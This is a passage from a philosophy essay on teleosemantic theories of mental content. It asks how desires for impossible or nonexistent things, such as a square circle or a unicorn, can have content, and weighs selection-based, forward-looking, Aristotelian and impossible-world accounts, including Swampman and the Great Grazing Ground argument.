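The first person to have a desire cannot have copied it. Clara did not get her desire for a square circle from anyone, so it has no ancestors and, if copying is the only source of its function, no function. She would then have spent years looking for a square circle without wanting one, while Leo, who learned the desire from her, would want one. Someone who thought of the square circle alone on an island and never told anyone would never want one either. People who form such desires independently may be common. Children who hunt for the greatest prime may each think of it for themselves soon after learning what a prime is, like finches that each discover blood.

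Koons and Pruss make a similar objection to using Millikan's account of functions to explain the mind. They imagine Sim, a distant ancestor of ours in whom the neural structures responsible for consciousness first appeared. On Millikan's account, a mutation has no function in the generation in which it first occurs, since it has not yet helped anything to reproduce. So Sim would not have been conscious, although Sim's children would have been. Koons and Pruss add that this would make consciousness useless, because the children, assuming they had no further relevant mutations, would have behaved much as Sim did.

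The objection is about consciousness, but it also applies to desires. Clara and Leo draw, reject and erase in the same way, so if only Leo wants a square circle, his wanting it makes no difference to what he does. A defender may reply that differences in history often have no effect on how a thing works now. For example, a perfect forgery buys as much as a genuine banknote. The comparison doesn't help much, because we explain Leo's drawings by saying what he wants, but nobody explains a purchase by saying that the banknote was genuine.

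Millikan could accept that Clara wants nothing, as she accepts that an accidental double of a living person has no functions, but part of her defence of the claim about the double doesn't extend to Clara. She argues that present dispositions are only a mark of purpose, as red litmus paper is a mark of acidity, and that in our world the mark never misleads, because nothing as complex as a living creature has ever come about without the right sort of history. But every copied desire began with someone who behaved just as if they wanted something. If these people wanted nothing, the mark would mislead at the start of every tradition.

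Selection within a single life is another possible solution. According to Roloff, Garson and Papineau hold that a thing can acquire a function through selection even if it is not a copy of anything. Clara may have had many interests, and the search for a square circle may have outlasted the rest because she enjoyed it. Her desire would then have the function of giving her enjoyment, which is again the wrong function. The desire would also have no function until it had outlasted another interest.

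Bauer's account of learning avoids the delay. He argues that a standard, which he calls an ideal, can exist before anything has met it. His clearest example is learning the slapshot in ice hockey, where he knew from the start what a good shot looked like. That knowledge already has content, so the example can't help explain content. But he also describes a bear learning to break open logs for grubs. Its early attempts fail, and their failure helps explain why it tries something different, so the learning can be for breaking open logs before the bear has broken any.

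Like the bear, Clara changes her approach after each failure. The bear eventually gets its grubs, which shows what it was trying to do, but none of Clara's drawings will ever succeed. The only evidence of what would count as success for her comes from her reasons for rejecting drawings. She rejects some because they are not round and others because they lack four corners, and these reasons involve her concepts of a circle and a square.

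The best reply to the problem of the first holder is therefore that Clara's desire gets its content from the concepts that compose it, which have their own histories. The desire has this content from the moment she forms it, and the same would be true of a desire formed by someone alone on an island.

This reply only moves the delay back. The first creature that could join two concepts had no predecessors whose successes gave the joining mechanism a function, so its compound thoughts at first had no content. But it would have used the mechanism many times, and learning could have given the mechanism a function within the creature's lifetime. Even if it did not, it is much easier to accept that some remote ancestor's compound thoughts lacked content than that Clara does not want what she has spent years looking for.

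If Clara's desire gets its content from composition, Leo's can too, since he also has the concepts of a square and a circle. Copying may still explain why so many people in the club have the desire, but it isn't needed to explain the desire's content.

Deference can do more for someone who lacks the concepts. A small child in the club who has never learned what a circle is might want whatever Clara is looking for. Pruss observes that one person can defer to another about what to aim at, and gives the example of a Christian who pursues what God has in mind for him. Deference could also give content to the concept of a child who has merely overheard the word "phlogiston". The child's concept would be about whatever the chemists' concept was about, provided that theirs contained a description and so had content. If Clara had been looking for borogroves, the small child's desire would have had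 no content, because hers would have had none.

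## Functions that do not depend on the past

Clara could be the first person to want a square circle because her concepts of a square and a circle each had a history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature without any such history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical replica of Davidson, which philosophers call Swampman. It walks and talks as he would, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On the selected-effect definition, its heart therefore does not have the function of pumping blood, and its thoughts are not about anything. Likewise, a swamp replica of Leo would draw four corners, round them off and groan, but it would not want a square circle or anything else.

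Davidson agreed that his replica would mean nothing by its words. Many other philosophers find that hard to believe, and some think the problem already arises for the functions of bodily organs. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. Teeth there would grind food and hearts would pump blood, but none of these organs would have a function if functions came only from selection.

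### Replies in defence of history

Papineau used to answer that a good theory may overrule intuitions about Swampman. *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* reports that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, changed his mind by asking whether it would then be all right to eat Swamppeople. Swamppeople might still be conscious, but so, presumably, are cattle, and most people accept the painless killing of cattle. Killing is clearly wrong when the victim can make plans and form relationships, which requires contentful states.

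Papineau's new answer is that the Swampman case is irrelevant because it is imaginary. We pick out beliefs and desires by the roles they play, much as we pick out water as the colourless, tasteless liquid we drink. Chemists found that H₂O plays that role in our world. A story about another world where a different liquid plays it doesn't refute them, though a thirsty traveller there would be right to drink that liquid. Similarly, according to teleosemantics, states with a history of selection play the roles of belief and desire in our world, and an imaginary Swampman doesn't refute this. Eating a Swampman would still be wrong, because we care about the role, whatever plays it. Papineau concedes that if there were plenty of real Swamppeople, the teleosemantic claim would be false.

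That concession could become awkward. *Functions and mental representation* describes how genetic engineers could produce humanlike individuals who were not naturally selected in the sense the theory requires, and concludes that representation had better not depend on selection. Papineau could reply that these people would have a selectional history of a sort, since he says an artificial brain implant would have one through the beliefs and desires of the technician who made it.

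Peter Schulte objects that the comparison with water fails. Being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but a state's present powers come from its present make-up, which Swampman's states share with those of the person he duplicates. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, replies that the nature of a kind can be a historical relation and need not be something inside its members. He holds that selection is what unites representations as a natural kind, but allows that history may add little to our understanding of how representations work now, and that philosophers can productively study them using functions that don't depend on history. If he is right, Swampman doesn't force anyone to give up a historical account of representation, but there is also little harm in trying to do without one.

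A different defence grants Swampman beliefs and desires but denies that they can be true or false. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* builds on an example of Dretske's, in which a whirlwind assembles a perfect copy of his Toyota. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but the gauge does not have the function of indicating fuel. The paper adds the example of a machine that takes moulds of objects and produces small plastic models of them. A model of a hat represents the particular hat that served as its template, but if the machine breaks and produces a blob that looks like Elvis by chance, the blob does not represent Elvis. According to the paper, the brain builds models of regularities in the world in a similar way, but Swampman's brain never had any templates. If he woke up on a planet slightly different from ours, nothing would determine which of his judgements were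 false.

The argument is convincing for thoughts about particular people and places, but less so for the thought that the swamp is wet. It also makes thoughts about nonexistent objects harder to explain, since no unicorn ever served as a template for Ann's concept. A defender of this theory would have to say that her concept is built from others that did have templates.

### What a trait would do

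On Bigelow and Pargetter's forward-looking definition, a trait has a biological function when it gives an organism a propensity that improves the organism's chances of survival in its natural habitat. A propensity can exist without ever being exercised. A vase that nobody ever drops is still fragile, and most bees never use their stings. Bigelow and Pargetter also argue that defining functions historically prevents them from explaining what biologists use them to explain. If pumping is the heart's function because it helped hearts to persist, we can't then say that hearts persisted because they had that function.

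On a definition of function that does not depend on the past, a useful trait has its function the first time it appears. This helps explain the Wright brothers' desire for an aeroplane, which had a real chance of success in 1902. But it is unclear whether success would improve their chances of survival, since a crash in 1908 badly injured Orville.

Doctors listen to heartbeats to diagnose illness, so the sound now helps people survive, but alerting doctors is surely not its function. Bigelow and Pargetter admit that their theory seems to imply that it is. They suggest that the sound doesn't have this function because it is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not anyone listened.

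Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it can do that helps to explain what a larger system can do. The heart's function is to pump because its pumping explains how the body circulates nutrients, and that is as true of Swampman as of anyone. This definition has trouble with malfunction, because a damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin would not have the function of secreting it. Bigelow and Pargetter also take it to make functions depend on what interests us, so that a kidney has one function for an anatomist and another for a chef. They object that no physicist thinks mist is for making rainbows, though people take an interest in them. This dependence on interests is a further problem for a theory of content, because being interested in something is already an intentional state.

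Bence Nanay's theory allows for malfunction. In *A Modal Theory of Function* (2010), he raises much the same objection to historical definitions as Koons and Pruss raise to copying, that we can't tell which earlier items count as hearts without already knowing what hearts are for. A malformed heart may neither look nor work like the others. Common descent doesn't help either, because an eagle's wings descend from the forelegs of ancient amphibians and would come out as being for crawling. The natural way to exclude the amphibians is to say that their forelimbs were for something else, and that already uses the notion of function. So he defines the function of a single trait by what that very trait would do:

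*Doing F is a function of a trait if some relatively close possible worlds in which it does F, and this adds to the organism's inclusive fitness, are closer to the actual world than any in which it does F and this does not.*

A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because in nearby possible worlds it pumps and this benefits its owner. Swampman's heart has the same function for the same reason. The worlds must be "relatively close" to exclude far-fetched benefits. Scratching an ear would help anybody if it killed approaching predators, but the worlds in which it does so are very far away.

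### Purposes in the living organism

On the organisational account of Matteo Mossio and colleagues, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organism that in turn maintains the part. A heart, for example, circulates the blood that keeps it alive. This account avoids the objection that the purposes provided by selection belong to lineages rather than individuals. It also implies that Swampman's heart would acquire its function almost at once.

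*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) defends a related view, agential teleosemantics. Some philosophers of biology hold that natural selection is only a statistical summary of many lives and deaths and causes nothing. If so, the paper argues, selection can't provide the causal basis that a theory of content needs. On its account, the real causes are organisms that regulate their own development to stay adapted to their surroundings, and a representation gets its function from its role in this activity during the individual's life. These functions still depend on a past, though a short one, so the representations of a one-second-old Swampman would still lack them. The paper also doesn't explain how these functions would determine contents, so it doesn't settle how a thought could be about unicorns. A rule based on what a state has done for its owner would face the same difficulty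 as before, because no unicorn has done anything for Ann.

According to Fabian Hundertmark's summary in *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics*, Timothy Schroeder holds that a thing has the function of doing whatever a regulatory system regulates it towards doing. Such a system can register that a goal state has come about, and it uses feedback about its own state and output to reduce the difference between the present state and the goal. The regulation of body temperature is an example.

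### Reaching the unicorn

On Cummins's definition, Ann's desire can't have the function of getting her a unicorn, because it isn't capable of that. The desire does make her walk through forests and read old books about animals, but calling this a search for a unicorn relies on the content of the desire. The desire can't have this function on Bigelow and Pargetter's definition either, as long as Ann's natural habitat contains no unicorns.

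Nanay's definition looks more promising, because we can ask what getting a unicorn would do for Ann. However, *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (Nanay 2014) excludes beliefs, thoughts and desires from its theory of content, which covers only the representations that guide immediate action, such as those of a cup's position, size and weight when somebody reaches for it. There are possible worlds in which Ann gets a unicorn, so if we extend the theory to her desire, the first obstacle is whether any of those worlds is relatively close.

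For Nanay, which possible worlds count depends on what we are trying to explain. His eyes still have a function in a dark bedroom, because a world with the light on is close enough. If every photon vanished from the universe, we probably shouldn't count worlds with light. It is hard to say which of these two examples Ann's case resembles. A world where a genetic engineer has made a unicorn might be fairly close, while one where unicorns evolved would differ from ours over millions of years. Hundertmark notes that a theory meant to explain intentionality should not depend on explanatory interests, because they are themselves intentional.

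Two further obstacles would remain even if that one were removed. The definition makes the content of Ann's desire depend on whether a unicorn would do her any good. If, in the closest worlds where she gets one, it gores her, her desire is not for a unicorn. Nanay considers a similar problem about a man who catches a live hand grenade and dies. He answers that the man's representation of the grenade's position would have helped him duck in some nearby worlds, so it keeps its function. That works for the grenade's position, but there is no beneficial way to satisfy a desire to drink poison.

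On this definition, Ann's desire also has functions unrelated to unicorns. Suppose her search could easily lead her, tired and hungry, to an inn. In the closest worlds where the desire gets her a supper, the supper does her good, so getting supper is one of its functions. Nanay accepts that a trait can have several functions and suggests a way to rank them. Male baboons sometimes pick up an infant during a fight, either to protect it or to use it as a shield. To find the primary function, Nanay asks whether picking up an infant would still help a male if the infant were not his own. If it would, the behaviour is primarily for self-defence. By the same test, the primary function of Ann's desire is getting supper, because the inn would do her good even if she never found a unicorn.

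Hundertmark presents a more general dilemma for theories that do not appeal to history. These theories rely on dispositions, so they have to settle which circumstances count. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because we ignore the film, but a knight in armour is not vulnerable, because we take the armour into account. If an organism's actual body and surroundings count, its representations will lose their content whenever conditions are bad. If only standard conditions count, something has to make them standard, and he argues that this is plausibly design or past selection. Ann's case falls under the second half of the dilemma, since her actual surroundings contain no unicorns.

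Schroeder's account does best here. A smoke alarm can detect smoke even if the house never burns down, and Ann may likewise be able to recognise a unicorn even though she will never meet one. She would keep searching after seeing an ordinary horse, or after finding that a horse's horn was glued on, but she would stop if she met a real unicorn. We can therefore say what her search is regulated towards without mentioning any earlier success.

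van Hateren (2020), in *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality*, sets out to cover unicorns and Swampman together. He conjectures that organisms contain an internal process that continually estimates their own evolutionary fitness, including their future prospects. The estimate controls the rate of small random changes in the organism, so that it changes more when it is doing badly. A component of the process is about a factor that affects fitness, and an estimate can include a factor that doesn't exist, just as a shopkeeper can budget for customers who never come. The idea fits nonexistent objects well, but van Hateren says that there is no independent evidence yet that the process exists.

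### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

Leo's desire raises a problem about the word "would". Nanay spells out his definition using David Lewis's theory of conditionals. On that theory, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if either of these holds:

1. there is no possible world in which A is true;
2. some possible world in which A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any in which A is true and C is false.

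Let A be "Leo's desire gets him a square circle" and let C be "this adds to his fitness". A is not true in any possible world, so the conditional is true by clause 1. But clause 1 applies whatever C is, so it is equally true that if his desire got him a square circle, he would die immediately. Similarly, "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true because there is no unicorn in the room to make it false.

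Nanay sometimes puts his view briefly by saying that doing F is a function of a trait if its doing F would contribute to fitness. Read with clause 1, this formula gives Leo's desire the function of getting him a square circle. Unfortunately, it also gives his desire the function of finding the greatest prime, and gives both functions to the schoolchild's desire, Ann's desire and everybody's left foot. For any trait x and any impossible effect F,

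x has the function of doing F.

The formula thus fails to tell one impossible object from another, and it adds every impossible object to the content of every desire.

But the brief version is only a first approximation. Nanay's full definition corresponds to clause 2 alone and requires possible worlds in which the trait does F. He gives it in 2010 and repeats it in 2014, adding that none of these worlds may be the actual one. No possible world contains a square circle, so on this wording nothing has the function of producing one, and Leo's desire is not for a square circle.

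A propensity theory has a matching problem. Let S be Leo's survival and E his getting a square circle. To find out how far E would raise his chance of survival, we need the probability of S given E, which is usually defined as

P(S | E) = P(S and E) / P(E).

Since P(E) is zero, this fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. For the unicorn, P(E) may be tiny but need not be zero, and if it isn't zero, the fraction has a value. Someone could treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by this fraction, but they would still have to say how probable Leo's survival is, given something that can't happen.

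### Worlds where the impossible happens

Some philosophers think that clause 1 is a mistake. Daniel Nolan has a well-known example about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and it seems false that they would have cared. Timothy Williamson defends the standard view that both conditionals are true and the second only seems false. Philosophers who side with Nolan add impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. Leo has a square circle in some of these worlds, and the child finds the greatest prime in others, so the two effects are no longer the same. The conditional about Leo is then true only if the square circle does him good in the closest worlds where he gets one.

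Impossible worlds would make the theory hyperintensional, as it needs to be, but they raise problems, including one about distance. Nolan suggested that every impossible world is further from ours than any possible one. If so, a world with a square circle is further away than a world where scratching an ear kills predators. Nanay excludes the second as too distant, so he would have to exclude the first too. If we raised the distance limit to let in Leo's worlds, killing predators would become a function of scratching.

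It is also hard to say what would happen in an impossible world. We know roughly what a unicorn would do, because it would be an animal, and animals eat, run and kick. We can't use geometry to work out what Leo could do with a square circle, since geometry rules out square circles. Perhaps he would become famous and attract admirers, as Nanay supposes a man with unusually useful feet might. But the child who found the greatest prime would become famous too. So would Leo if his desire somehow led to the greatest prime, and by the definition his desire would then be for that as well. For each effect, the definition compares only the worlds in which the trait has that effect, so it doesn't weigh one effect against another. Telling impossible effects apart is therefore not enough to determine which of them Leo wants.

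A few philosophers believe that impossible worlds are as real as ours, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a biological theory of the mind. Most take them to be sets of sentences or propositions, so that a world with a square circle is a set that includes "Leo has a square circle". But the sentence belongs in that set because of what it means. If its meaning came from people's thoughts, the theory would be explaining the content of thoughts about square circles by appeal to that same content. A defender could avoid this circularity by explaining the meaning of "square circle" from the meanings of "square" and "circle", but the same explanation could then explain the content of Leo's desire directly, without impossible worlds.

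### Composition without a past

Composition doesn't require a history, and Schroeder's account shows how it might work without one. Nothing in Leo can register that there is a square circle, because there never is one. But he can register corners and roundness, and he would stop drawing only if one figure passed both checks. Similarly, suppose a room has a heater that runs whenever the temperature is below 25 degrees and a cooler that runs whenever it is above 15. Each machine could reach its goal alone, but when both are in the room, at least one is always running. If we can combine Leo's two checks into one goal, he wants a figure that is both round and four-cornered, and so does his swamp replica.

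Dropping history creates a problem at the step that combines them. Leo might be following a version of the rule that makes an exception for impossible combinations. Millikan's reply excluded this version because the exception played no part in past successes, but a theory without a past can't use that reply unchanged. It can appeal to successes that would occur in nearby possible worlds, where the exception also plays no part, but it then needs Millikan's assumption about simplicity too. Or it can appeal to Leo's dispositions, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a tired Leo might accept a square with rounded corners. To count that as a mistake, the theory has to specify which of his dispositions count as working properly, and Hundertmark's dilemma applies to that choice as well.

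## Aristotelian accounts: ends that belong to a thing's nature

When a tired Leo accepts a square with rounded corners, something has to make that a mistake. Aristotle's view that living things have ends by nature offers a possible answer. Nobody assigned them these ends, and the ends don't depend on what happened to earlier members of the species.

Ariew's *Platonic and Aristotelian Roots of Teleological Arguments in Cosmology and Biology* contrasts this view with Plato's, on which a divine craftsman made the world and its living things after an external model. For Aristotle, the end is internal to the organism. Roots grow downwards for the sake of nourishment, although plants know nothing about nourishment. A builder also acts for a goal, but is aware of it and can switch to other means.

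### What a thing is supposed to do

Koons and Pruss state the idea in terms of powers:

*For a substance to be supposed to produce E in circumstances C is for its nature to include a power to do so.*

A substance is a unified thing with its own nature, such as a sheep or an electron. That nature includes powers, such as an electron's power to repel other electrons, which is Koons's example in *Design and Teleology*. If an injury stops a sheep from walking, its nature still includes the power to walk, so the sheep is failing to do something it is supposed to do. An end can also be open-ended. Pruss (2025), in *Teleology and the normal/abnormal distinction*, suggests that the human body, in producing eyes, aims at seeing as well as possible, so sharper eyesight would always fit the aim better.

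Koons and Pruss arrive at their definition through functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain part in a pattern of inputs, outputs and other states. Statements about what would happen don't adequately describe this pattern. Suppose a woman in state S would pass into state T on hearing a certain noise, except that she is wearing a bomb that would explode if she heard it in that state. She never hears the noise, and the bomb never goes off. It is false that she would pass into T, yet she still has a mind.

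In another case from Koons and Pruss, a manipulator has a script for everything that happens in a woman's brain and would force her back to it if she deviated. By luck she never does, so the manipulator does nothing. But whatever state she had been in, the next state in the script would have followed, so the conditionals meant to describe her mind are false. They conclude that the pattern that describes her mind must consist of what her states are supposed to lead to. Makers' intentions and communities' rules already involve minds, so they can't be the ultimate source of this standard, which leaves natural selection and natural powers as possible sources.

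### Ann's unicorn without a history

Like a propensity, a power may never produce its effect. In *Teleology*, Tugby compares the directedness of a soluble substance that never dissolves with that of a belief about unicorns. George Molnar concluded that powers, even those of electrons, literally have intentionality. Koons agrees that a power is in a real sense "about" its effects.

Tugby reports that few defenders of powers have followed Molnar. Anna Marmodoro objects that a power strives to bring about its effect, while a person can have a belief about something without striving for it. Stephen Mumford points out that an arrow can be directed at a target without being about it. These objections seem right, and they show that a power's direction does not by itself give it content. Desires are closer to powers than beliefs are, because desires do move people towards things.

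An Aristotelian can explain the content of Ann's thoughts by treating her concept of a unicorn as a power to judge that something is a unicorn when a unicorn is in front of her. She can have this power even though she will never exercise it correctly. Koons and Pruss describe powers as coming from "essential or accidental natures", which seems to leave room for powers that people acquire by learning. The account doesn't require that any earlier unicorn helped anybody, and it doesn't depend on whether a unicorn would gore Ann or how different from ours a world with unicorns would be. It can therefore also cover what the Wright brothers wanted in 1902.

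If Ann judges that a horse with a glued-on horn is a unicorn, she has made a mistake, because her power is to make that judgement about unicorns. But she can also make it about a convincing fake. An Aristotelian says that her nature makes the first ability a power and the second a weakness. This answer is definite, but it doesn't explain the difference in any other terms.

Having a concept of something isn't enough to make Ann want it, since she can recognise wasps and doesn't want one. Human nature presumably doesn't include an urge for unicorns as it includes hunger. Hunger, as Robert Spaemann remarks in a passage that Feser quotes, exists before anyone decides to eat or fast. Thomas Aquinas holds in the *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent, *Question 13. Choice*) that nature fixes an animal's appetite on particular things, but fixes the human will only on the good in general. The will can then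 tend towards anything that reason presents as good. So Ann's nature need not include an urge for unicorns, as long as she can think of a unicorn and regard it as good. This reverses the order of Papineau's theory, in which beliefs get their contents from desires.

### The Great Grazing Ground

Koons and Pruss also argue that no account based on selection can be right. They first argue that a trait doesn't contribute to an animal's reproduction just by being active at the time. Suppose that rabbits twitch a leg whenever a cosmic ray strikes a certain point on the spinal cord, and that one rabbit did so while finding carrots. The twitch was part of what was going on as the rabbit survived, but twitching is not a function of its leg. They conclude that the trait must help explain why the animal survived or reproduced rather than not.

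The argument also needs a principle about regions of space and time that can't affect anything outside them, which Koons and Pruss call impotent:

*If two worlds are exact physical duplicates except in an impotent region, then for any instance of mindedness outside that region in one world there is an exactly similar instance in the other.*

1. Imagine a planet with a history like Earth's, except that every organism on the point of death instantly moves to the Great Grazing Ground, an impotent region with unlimited room. An exact fake corpse takes its place on the planet, and the organism dies on arrival.
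2. Selection works on this planet just as it does on Earth, so if minds depend on selection, the planet's creatures have minds like ours.
3. Now imagine a second world that is exactly like the first outside the Great Grazing Ground. Inside it, aliens rescue every organism that arrives, and the organism and its descendants live and reproduce for ever.
4. In the second world nothing dies or stops reproducing, so no trait explains why any organism survived or reproduced rather than not. There is therefore no selection.
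5. So (by 4) if minds depend on selection, the planet's creatures in the second world have no minds.
6. But (by 2 and the principle) if minds depend on selection, they do have minds.
7. So (by 5 and 6) minds do not depend on selection.

The same argument applies to forward-looking definitions of function. If every organism is certain to survive and reproduce, no trait adds to its chances.

A defender of selection could reject the principle. The aliens would then determine whether there are minds on the planet without being able to affect it, which Koons and Pruss call worse than magic. The defender might answer that the aliens cause nothing there, just as a man's death makes his wife a widow without affecting her if he dies where no news can reach her. Teleosemantic theorists already deny that Swampman thinks, because they hold that thought depends on more than a creature's present state.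 But it is harder to accept that whether we think depends on events that have never had any causal connection to us.

It is better to accept the principle and reject step 4. The birds now on the planet can fly because birds that couldn't fly left few offspring there, and this is true in both worlds. The Great Grazing Ground resembles a distant continent to which storms carry animals from an island. What happens to the animals there may explain the continent's wildlife, but not why the island's birds have wings. If we measure selection on the planet, both worlds have the same amount.

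Pruss has since proposed a case that avoids this reply. An alien has a script for the whole biological history of a planet like ours, and would correct any deviation before it affected survival or reproduction. If a bird had failed to fly away from a predator, the alien would have moved it to safety. By chance nothing ever deviates from the script, so the alien only watches. Even on the planet itself, it is therefore false that the bird would have failed to reproduce if it had not flown. Pruss finds it deeply implausible that an alien could destroy functions just by watching.

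The defender can answer that functions depend on what actually produced the result. The mains supply keeps a hospital's lights on even if a backup generator would take over when it failed. The defender then needs some way to exclude the rabbit's twitch other than asking whether the rabbit would have survived without it. That seems possible, because the twitch played no part in finding or eating the carrots, whereas the wings did carry the bird away.

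The principle is also awkward for Pruss. He allows that there could be animals physically indistinguishable from sheep that are by nature six-legged, and so all defective. If minds depend on natures of this kind, physical duplicates could differ in their minds, unless powers count as physical. Pruss may still be entitled to use the principle against physicalists, who are its target. Even if the argument succeeded against selection-based accounts, the Aristotelian would still have to explain thoughts about impossible objects.

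### No power to make a square circle

Many defenders of powers also use them to explain possibility. On a simple version of this view, a state of affairs is possible if and only if something has a power to bring it about. So if something had a power to make a square circle, square circles would be possible. Vetter defends a view of this kind in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* and lists Pruss among the philosophers attracted to it.

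Vetter replies to Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan, who argue that some dispositions concern impossible things. In one of their examples, Jane is disposed to be surprised if there is a detectable round square in front of her. Vetter suggests that some such dispositions may really be responses to a belief, so that Jane would be surprised if she believed there was a round square there. But this doesn't work for Heidi, who is disposed to prove a certain mathematical conjecture if there is a proof of it. The conjecture is false but unrefuted, and merely believing it would not enable her to prove it.

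Vetter therefore argues against all such dispositions. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for Venus, as the evening star and as the morning star. Suppose that Hari is an excellent astronomer with no interest in logic. If there were impossible dispositions, he would be disposed to make a great discovery if Hesperus is not Phosphorus, but not if Phosphorus is not Phosphorus. His disposition would then depend on which name we used, but real dispositions do not. If a door is called both Dora and Doris, a key that opens Dora opens Doris. Vetter concludes that there are no impossible dispositions. An opponent could accept the argument only for dispositions that involve named things and keep the one about the round square, but Vetter regards this as ad hoc.

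Tugby describes a theory of powers by Nick Kroll that is equally unfavourable to Leo. On this theory, a process directed at an end would reach that end if it continued without interruption. Leo could draw for ever without interruption and never produce a square circle, so his drawing is not directed at one. The conditional that he would produce a square circle if he continued without interruption is not trivially true, because its antecedent is possible, unlike those of the conditionals about what he would do with a square circle. Ann's search through forests without unicorns would fail the same test. But she can still have a power to recognise a unicorn that her surroundings never activate, whereas no possible surroundings could activate a power to recognise a square circle.

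A remark by Koons and Pruss about a different problem is more helpful. They consider a substance with one power to produce E in circumstances C and another to produce something incompatible with E in the same circumstances. They think one option is to accept that the substance is supposed to do both and will necessarily fail at one. Each power has a possible effect, and only the combination is impossible. Similarly, if Leo's desire includes one requirement that a figure be round and another that the same figure have four corners, he can fall under both without having an impossible power. We still need to explain why both requirements apply to one figure, and the natural answer is that Leo is thinking of one figure that is both round and four-cornered.

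### Wishing for the impossible

Aristotle allows for desires like Leo's, which nothing could fulfil. In *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes wishing from choosing. We choose only what we think we could bring about by our own efforts, but we can wish for things outside our control, such as an athlete's victory, and even for the impossible. Wishing is also more for a goal, while we choose the means to it, as when we wish to be healthy and choose what will make us healthy. Aristotle adds that opinions can also be about impossible things.

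Aquinas takes this distinction further, arguing that people choose a thing because it leads to an end, and that something impossible can't lead to anything. People who come to an impossible step while deliberating therefore abandon the plan. He considers the objection that Aristotle speaks of willing the impossible, and replies that such willing is incomplete. He explains that some call it "velleity" because the person would will the thing if it were possible. He also accepts that people sometimes choose something they believe is possible but is in fact impossible for them.

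This fits the search for the greatest prime well. A schoolchild who has never seen Euclid's proof thinks the number can be found and chooses to look for it. Once the child understands the proof, the child can at most wish there were such a number. Leo can choose to go on drawing until he notices that nothing could be both round and square. After that, he can only wish there were such a figure.

However, the remark about velleity can't serve as a definition of a wish for something like a square circle. On the standard theory of conditionals, any conditional with an impossible antecedent is true, including "if a square circle were possible, Leo would will it". The same conditional is true of people who have never thought about square circles, so everyone would have an incomplete will for every impossible object. Immortality is different, because living bodies could have been made of something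 that lasts, and only some people would then have wanted to live for ever.

Aquinas uses the conditional to explain a word, so he doesn't need it as a definition. His own account of what a person wants begins with the intellect, which presents an object to the will. On this account, Leo's wish is for a square circle because he thinks of one, but how he can think of one still needs to be explained.

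### How finely natures distinguish ends

In a 2018 post, Pruss discusses Leibniz's view that the world consists of simple substances called monads, all of which have perceptions, many of them unconscious. Suppose that Alice is a monad with a range of possible states, and that for each state there is some state of affairs such that it is good for Alice to be in that state precisely insofar as the state of affairs obtains. Pruss thinks it is reasonable to say that the state represents the state of affairs. He compares this to plants that turn towards the sun. It is good for such a plant if the state of its petals matches the sun's position, and this requires nothing mental.

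Pruss adds that teleological features are "apt to be hyperintensional". If so, his suggestion could give different contents to beliefs that can never be true. It would be good for Leo to believe that here is a square circle precisely insofar as there is one here, and good for the child to believe that there is a greatest prime precisely insofar as there is one. These would be different conditions even though neither can be met.

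In the post, Pruss does not argue for the claim, but the plant example gives it some support. In every possible situation where the petals face the sun, the petals face the sun and there is no greatest prime. It would be absurd to conclude that prime numbers have anything to do with what is good for a plant. So natural ends seem to distinguish between conditions that always hold together. But the example gives no reason to believe the further claim that a nature can include an end that nothing could ever meet.

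Pruss identifies teleological properties with causal powers, and these may be hyperintensional in the way he needs even if Vetter is right that powers do not depend on names. Two properties that always go together are still distinct properties rather than one property with two names. For example, one machine could sort triangles by measuring their sides and another by measuring their angles. Both would pick out the same triangles, but by responding to different features.

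In 2023 Pruss made another suggestion, this time about action. He doubts that every action has an end. Someone who wants to learn about a new subject may not know enough to say what there is to find out, but does want to know more. Pruss therefore describes an action by a set O of possible outcomes, an ordering ≤ of them and a subset S of O. To write x ≤ y means that the agent pursues y at least as much as x. The action succeeds if its outcome is in S, and S has to meet one condition:

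if x is in S and x ≤ y, then y is in S.

If a runner would be satisfied with any time under four minutes but would like to be as fast as possible, S contains every run under four minutes, and faster runs come higher in the ordering. For Leo, S has to be empty, because no possible outcome contains a square circle. The empty set meets the condition trivially, but S is also empty for the child who is looking for the greatest prime. Their orderings may still differ if Leo prefers some drawings to others and the child prefers some numbers to others. But someone who wanted a square circle or nothing would not rank any possible outcome above any other, and neither would someone who wanted the greatest prime or nothing.

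The child's search for the greatest prime can't be an open-ended search for larger and larger primes, either. Someone who wanted only that would be glad to learn from Euclid's proof that primes never run out, but the proof disappoints the child.

Sometimes there is no outcome structure at all. In Pruss's example, no outcomes correspond to knowing more about borogroves, because the word is nonsense. He therefore proposed that a person acts along a *conception* of an outcome structure, which may not correspond to any real one. This distinguishes Leo from the child, because their conceptions differ. But a conception already has content, so the proposal presupposes what a theory of content has to explain. This is not a fault in Pruss's account, since he was offering only a theory of action.

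His suggestion about Leibniz can't fill the gap directly. It explains what a state represents by when the state is good to be in, but it isn't true that a conception of a square circle is good to have precisely insofar as there are square circles. The suggestion works better for the concepts of a square and a circle. It is good for Leo to classify a thing as a square precisely insofar as it is one, and the same holds for circles. If he can apply both concepts to a single thing, he can conceive of a square circle. The person who seeks borogroves has no such concepts to combine, only a nonsense word.

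### Ends and the way a mind represents them

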